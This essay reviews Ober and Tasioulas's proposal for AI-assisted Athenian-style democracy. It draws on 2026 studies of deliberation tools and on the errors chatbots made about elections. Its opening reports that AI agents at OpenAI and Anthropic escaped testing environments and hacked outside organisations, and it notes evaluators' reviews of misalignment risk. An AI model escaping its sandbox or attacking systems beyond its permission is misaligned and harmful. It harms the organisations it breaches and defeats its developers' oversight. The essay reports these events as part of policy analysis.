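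Evidence from 2026 has made the forecasts harder to dismiss. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that AI agents at both companies broke out of testing environments that summer and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. These agents did real damage that no outside criminal or hostile government had directed, though it fell far short of human extinction. The white paper treats such dangers as much less concrete than bias or unemployment.

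Outside evaluators have also examined the danger, though not always closely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed what Anthropic had written about misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

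METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data to examine the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The first finding offers Ober and Tasioulas some reassurance about the July models, but not about later ones, because the companies are racing to make them more powerful.

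Citizens may also want safety to come first. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that recent polling shows substantial public concern about AI and the data centres that power it, though this concern covers much more than survival. Ober and Tasioulas would want people to hear evidence and argue before deciding anything, which a poll doesn't require. But people would probably not care less about survival after deliberating.

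People would have a good reason to put safety first. A society can usually correct a mistake about privacy or jobs later, but it cannot recover from its own destruction. At the head of their chapter on regulation, Ober and Tasioulas quote Aristotle's remark that the state "came about as a means of securing life itself" and continues for the sake of the good life. They can still insist that the public, rather than specialists, should decide how much safety it wants and what to give up for it, but that does not show that safety is the wrong priority.

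### Soft despotism

Brendan McCord, chair of the Cosmos Institute, replied to his hosts at the Athens conference in June 2024. In his remarks, which the institute published, he agrees that AI should be a tool for human flourishing but fears centralised power more than markets. He calls hard despotism the greatest evil of the twentieth century and asks whether soft despotism will be the defining threat of the twenty-first. By soft despotism he means a gentle loss of autonomy, in which people passively live under a protective state or satisfy preferences that algorithms have planted in them.

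McCord also says that Aristotle, Ober and Tasioulas all misjudge the market, which has brought modern medicine, more leisure and almost unlimited access to creative works. This is a little unfair to the white paper. Ober and Tasioulas call the market "invaluable" for economic freedom and innovation, and argue only that people also need other things.

His fear of central power is harder to answer. A public body that can restrain a large AI company needs investigators, technical staff and the power to punish, and ordinary citizens will not run it from day to day. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission, for example, is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, although lawyers question whether the rules, which exempt research, cover incidents during testing. The Commission is one of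 the few public bodies with real power over these companies, and it is the kind of expert bureaucracy that Ober and Tasioulas distrust.

The white paper points out that training AI systems is so expensive that it concentrates power in a few companies, so leaving AI to the market would not keep power dispersed. Some form of central power is therefore hard to avoid, and citizens have a better chance of correcting a government they can vote out than a company they do not own.

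### Town, state and world

Ober and Tasioulas's safeguard against central power is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision should be made as close as possible to the people it most affects. Local communities would settle local questions, and the state would remain the main community to which citizens owe duties. An international body could overrule states only when the conditions for living, or for living well, were at risk and states could not fix the problem themselves. Ober and Tasioulas think some AI regulation meets this test, as some environmental regulation does. One reason is that a few rich countries and companies design systems that affect people everywhere, including many in the Global South who have no say in them.

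They would let countries differ a good deal within a common framework, rather than have the whole world copy one of the three leading approaches. They think China gives too much weight to the state, the United States to the market and the European Union to individual rights.

Catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate for international rules, since an AI agent that escapes in one country can break into computers in another. But such rules would move some of the most important decisions about AI to the level furthest from ordinary citizens. In Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas grants that there is no unified global citizenry, but answers that democratic states can cooperate on the basis of self-government even if they disagree about liberal rights. That might help governments reach an agreement, but it does not explain how citizens would share in running whatever those governments set up.

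In the white paper, Ober and Tasioulas make only one specific proposal for global rules, a human right to a human decision. This right would cover decisions that seriously affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as hiring, prison sentences, welfare benefits and priority for medical treatment. They would ban AI from making some of these decisions. For others, people could choose a human decision-maker instead or appeal to one. They argue that even an accurate machine judge would lack things that litigants reasonably want: an explanation giving the reasons that actually led to the verdict, someone to hold accountable, and the sympathy of a fellow human being.

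The right would have a drawback where courts are slow. The white paper reports a backlog of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and a prisoner awaiting trial might gladly give up human sympathy for a faster decision. Unlike a ban, an opt-out respects that preference. Ober and Tasioulas say that their case is not conclusive and leave the details to democratic publics.

### Who gets to see, and who gets to decide

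To govern AI, citizens need to know what it can do, but some of the best evidence is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who fears an AI race. But in Ober's theory of how citizens use expertise, they judge experts by their reputations and arguments. If the evidence is secret, citizens can assess the arguments only in part and must rely much more on reputation.

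In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly over whether humans should hand decisions to superintelligent machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decisions, and in many cases should. She also cited Amodei's remark that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both defended human control. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reported that Suleyman, whose wave metaphor the white paper had attacked, agreed with Amodei.

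Ober does not appear to have commented on the dispute. Amodei's words are close to his, but Ober means much more by democracy than elections and regulators. The general demand that humans stay in charge is much weaker than what Ober wants, because a company could meet it by leaving its own executives in charge.

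## How could AI help citizens to rule, and would it work?

Ober proposes a modern version of Athenian government as an alternative to rule by executives and experts. AI would do some of the work that citizens of a small state could do face to face. In Aristotle's time Athens had about 30,000 citizens, all adult men. They belonged to 139 demes, the towns, villages and neighbourhoods of Attica, which managed their own local business. Each year the Athenians chose a Council of 500 by lottery. Members had to be over 30 and could serve only twice in their lives, and not in consecutive years, so a large share of citizens, including Socrates, served at some point.

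The Council worked in ten teams of 50, each with roughly equal numbers from the coast, the inland villages and the city. If it received a proposal to buy grain before a bad winter, for example, the Council would debate it, with one team presiding, and put it on the Assembly's agenda, with or without a recommendation. The Assembly met at dawn about 40 times a year, and 6,000 to 8,000 citizens came. A herald announced the proposal and invited any Athenian who wished to speak for it, against it or for an amendment, such as a limit on the price. The nine Council members in charge used the crowd's reactions to decide which version to put forward, and the citizens then voted. A citizen who did not speak still helped to decide, and he might be chosen by lot for the Council the next year.

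### The same procedure with AI

Ober and Tasioulas would drop the exclusion of women and the use of public slaves, and adapt the rest. They sketch the modern version in under two pages, so an example helps. Suppose a health service wants to close a small town's hospital and move its work to a city an hour away.

AI would first sort the issue by whom it affects most, so that those people could deliberate and decide. The townspeople are affected, but so are patients in the city, the nurses, and everyone who pays for the health service. Whoever decides which of these groups can vote may settle the result, since the town will probably vote to keep its hospital and the taxpayers may not. Ober told the podcast Democracy Paradox that the question of who gets to take part is "insoluble", because citizens have to define who the citizens are. He was talking about membership of a state, but the same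 problem arises here. Software can estimate what each group stands to lose, but deciding which losses should entitle people to a vote is a political judgement that citizens should make in public.

If the affected group is too large to meet, AI would help to draw a random council from it. This is the least impressive use of AI in the plan, since the Athenians drew lots with a slotted slab of stone and any computer can pick names at random. The harder problem is that most people invited to a modern citizens' assembly decline, so the organisers are left with those who are keen to take part. A legal duty to serve, like jury duty, would probably do more to solve this than a better algorithm.

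The council would then receive expert opinion that AI had generated on the issue. Later, AI would act as a "trusted expert" for the whole assembly of affected citizens. Somebody has to decide what goes into this advice. A briefing on the hospital could open with the patients who might die on a longer ambulance journey, or with those whom a larger surgical unit might save. Ober and Tasioulas want "responsible human agents" to monitor the system, but do not say who would appoint these people or how citizens could overrule them. If the health service appoints them, the body that wants to close the hospital will control the briefing.

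Relying on a single trusted expert also departs from Athenian practice. Athenian citizens heard rival speakers and worked out whom to believe, and Ober's theory of how a crowd pools its expertise depends on their doing so. If everyone relies on one adviser, experts rule again, even though citizens still cast all the votes. Ober and Tasioulas warn that AI could enable "elite capture" by becoming the expert that makes the important decisions, but they do not describe an institution that would prevent it.

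The best solution would be to keep the rivalry between advisers. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly already hears from a range of experts. An AI-assisted council could give each side its own adviser, publish the sources, and let members question the advisers and ask for more evidence. Citizens would have to listen to a lot of disagreement, as the Athenians did.

In the assembly, every citizen would receive the same curated information in the language and format that suited them best. This would help people who read poorly or speak a minority language. But people can learn different things from the same facts depending on the format. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), an online experiment on urban planning, randomly varied the format in which people received shared information, and this affected both what they retained and how they then used an AI dialogue partner. With millions of personal versions,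 nobody could check that all of them were fair. A few fixed versions, open to everyone, would suit each reader less well but would be much easier to trust.

Finally, before a decisive vote, AI would circulate rival proposals and measure how many people supported each one and how strongly. Measuring strength of feeling is risky because it rewards exaggeration. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that add up the intensity of people's preferences, and favours rankings instead. Athenians could exaggerate too, by shouting, but that took effort and everyone present could hear it. Online, only the operator would see the responses unless the law required their publication, and the operator could suppress a proposal by falsely reporting that few people liked it.

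### Eight thousand councils

Athens had one Council seat a year for every 60 citizens. At that ratio, a country with 250 million adults, slightly fewer than the United States has, would need about 4.2 million seats a year, or some 8,300 councils of 500. The gap is even larger than this suggests, because Athenians under 30 could not serve, which left fewer than 60 eligible men for each seat. With a single national council of 500, an adult would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of serving in fifty years.

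The Assembly is just as hard to copy. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of Athenian citizens attended a typical meeting. The equivalent today would be meetings of 50 to 67 million people, held forty times a year.

Taking turns at ruling is therefore possible in a large country only if most of the ruling is local, so the proposal depends heavily on subsidiarity. Each of the 8,300 councils would serve about 30,000 adults, as the Athenian one did. Councils of that size could run schools and roads and perhaps debate a hospital, but they could not set interest rates or regulate a global AI company. On national questions, almost everyone would share in ruling only by following a huge online assembly and voting in it, which is much more than voting every few years but much less than sitting on the Council.

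Ober has long considered how size affects self-government. He told an interviewer, Movroydis, that government gets more complicated as people with more varied interests join the bargaining, and he named federalism as one solution. On Democracy Paradox, he used Rome as a warning. He said it probably had more than two million citizens by Julius Caesar's time, but many felt they no longer had any say, and soldiers became more loyal to their commanders than to the Republic.

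He was also more accepting of elections in these interviews than in the white paper. In Stanford News' *The future of democracy rests on the civic bargain, Stanford scholar argues*, he says that citizens may govern directly or through "elected and accountable representatives". The arithmetic supports this earlier view. Councils chosen by lot could do much of the local work, while a parliament could handle most national business and a mass assembly could consider a few very large questions.

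### What the trials have found

Ober and Tasioulas briefly cite Taiwan as evidence that digital tools can help citizens take part. Its vTaiwan process helped officials, citizens and companies such as Uber negotiate new rules, using software called Pol.is. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. Tessler and colleagues note that such tools can include a very large number of people but may miss the reasoning behind their views. Taiwan's government kept the final decision, so the case is better evidence that these tools can help governments consult citizens than that they can help citizens rule.

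Most current uses of AI similarly help governments listen to citizens without giving citizens any power to decide. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a study, conducted with the OECD, of 50 cases from 22 countries. The most widespread uses were making sense of large numbers of comments, answering questions through virtual assistants, and translation.

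The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, comes closer to the assembly's search for a proposal with wide support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants. Each member of a group of up to five wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose the leading statements. The members then ranked those statements themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a set of revisions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

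According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. Groups that used the machine ended up less divided, while groups that talked without a mediator did not. A demographically representative British sample gave similar results. The preference for the machine was narrow, and its bigger advantage was speed, since it needed seconds and a person needed several minutes.

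But the participants never spoke to one another, and the designers chose not to consider whether people's opinions were based on good information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the "trusted expert", the riskiest part of Ober and Tasioulas's plan.

We also learn little from it about large groups. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at DeepMind, suggest a way to include 1,000 residents. The machine would find common ground at each of 100 tables of ten, then among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten clusters. The same method would need nine rounds for 250 million adults, and only the first would use what ordinary citizens wrote. Tessler and colleagues admit that with 1,000 opinions it is already hard to check whether a statement reflects views that anyone holds, and that a search for wide approval might produce something short and bland.

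Bland agreement would be a particular problem for Ober. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Ober's reason is more practical. He told Stanford News that citizens should give up the idea of consensus and haggle until both sides are better off. Everyone can sign a statement like "We all value good local care", but a bargain would involve a trade, such as the town losing its surgical ward and getting an ambulance station. The Habermas Machine writes statements, and nobody has shown that it can broker a trade.

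There is better evidence for a more modest use of AI, which is to help people reflect before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some talked through their views beforehand with a chatbot instructed not to direct them, some reflected without help, and some did neither. On a standard index of discussion quality, the chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had not reflected and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected unaided. The first figure means that a typical chatbot group did better than about 62 per cent of the groups that had not reflected. The benefit was largest where people disagreed. A better discussion doesn't guarantee a better decision, but this use closely fits Ober's idea of an intelligent tool, because the people still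 do the arguing.

AI can also inform people. *AI and democracy* (Page 2026) describes an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which using AI to investigate political questions made people more accurate, by about as much as an ordinary internet search did. This is reassuring about AI, but people have had search engines for decades without coming much closer to governing themselves as the Athenians did.

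Some people may not want AI involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not tried a real system, so experience might change their minds. If it does not, an AI-assisted assembly will over-represent people who trust AI, who may be the least likely to notice when it misleads them.

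*Habermolt* (2026) presents a more radical answer to the problem of scale. Its developers observe that human attention limits participation even with a mediator, so they built a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Such agents might reach sensible decisions, but Ober thinks that taking part is good for the people who do it, and on this platform they don't deliberate themselves.

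Citizens can also deliberate about AI in the traditional way. In 2026, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use it. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they spent more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. This closely matches what Ober and Tasioulas would like to see, except that few people were involved. The county has over 800,000 residents, so only about one in 20,000 took part.

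That ratio also weakens the hope that participation will break the cycle of technocracy and populism. In *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, Welp (2026) argues that mini-publics (small groups of citizens who meet to deliberate) cannot restore trust or stop populism. One reason to agree with her is that an angry voter will probably never sit on one, and may see little difference between forty strangers and a committee of experts.

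### Persuasion and error outside the assembly

Even a well-run assembly could not control what its members read elsewhere. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI threatens popular initiatives and referendums, which citizens themselves can start. Altman, a political scientist in Chile, has long regarded these votes as safety valves for public discontent. A campaign that needed hundreds of volunteers had to persuade hundreds of people to help, but AI makes it easier to draft a law, find sympathetic voters, collect their signatures and tailor the arguments to each of them. He thinks this will make such votes more frequent but erode deliberation and weaken civil society.

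Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretive network uses AI to put mass deportation on the ballot within weeks. Invented personas of mothers and retired soldiers flood online forums, and the measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote. His real cases are less dramatic. For example, a fake recording of a candidate circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but he says only that it potentially swayed the result.

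Ober and Tasioulas's plan has some protection that an ordinary referendum lacks, because a council chosen by lot would set the agenda and a campaign could not bypass it by collecting signatures. But invented soldiers could still influence the wider assembly, and they could inflate the measured support for a proposal unless the system verified that each response came from a citizen. Nobody can hold an invented soldier responsible for what it says. In Athens, speakers had to appear in person, and Ober told Democracy Paradox that the Athenians held people responsible for the predictable effects of their public speech, which is how he explains the trial of Socrates.

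David Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. A secretive network would be unlikely to watermark its content voluntarily, but independent audits would also be useful for checking the assembly's own "trusted expert."

Today's chatbots would be poorly suited to that job. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, cover more than 150,000 answers that seven AI products gave about close races in the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth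 for ChatGPT. When the researchers put questions about voting to the chatbots in Spanish, 32 per cent of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English. That gap is a bad sign for a plan to give everyone the same information in their own language.

Such mistakes could reach many voters. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that millions of Americans now use AI to learn about elections, and that chatbots also recommend candidates. Schaul and Duncan (2026) also found frequent errors when they analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. One chatbot listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The mistakes often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

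A system that drew only on vetted material should do better than a chatbot searching the open web. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a plan to test a nonpartisan assistant called VoteMate, which uses verified ballot data, against the leading general models. But whether a town would be better off without its hospital is a harder question than the date of an election, because there is no official answer to check.

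### Who pays for civic education?

Ober and Tasioulas say that their plan needs citizens who are willing and able to meet the demands of their own civic education, who gain experience of deciding together, and who can tell common interests from factional ones. They write that AI could help with the education, "but it cannot create the motivation for it".

Ober doubts that citizens are motivated enough at present. He told Stanford News that modern democracies are struggling partly because too many citizens take the benefits for granted and will not accept the burdens. He uses "education" to mean much more than school lessons. He thinks people have to learn how to negotiate, and he told Movroydis that they must keep reminding one another that they share a project. The Romans did this with stories like that of Cincinnatus, who left his plough to lead the army and returned to it after winning.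 Ober admitted on Democracy Paradox that this is a "long game" and that he has no quick solution.

Athenians learned much of their citizenship by practicing it, starting in their own demes. This is a good reason to give local councils real decisions, even some that an official could make just as well. By Aristotle's time, Athens also paid citizens to attend the Assembly and to serve on the Council and on juries, rather than relying on public spirit alone. A modern state that wants a nurse with two children to spend 25 hours on hospital finance should expect to pay her for it.

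AI might also make people less willing to learn, by making it easier to manage without learning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum, asked AI which candidates best matched his values, and voted accordingly. He also warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases, which Ober and Tasioulas say citizens must guard against. This was a sensible way for a busy person to choose a school board, but someone who did it at every election would get little practice in judging candidates. Rand could check his choices only because he had friends who followed local politics themselves.
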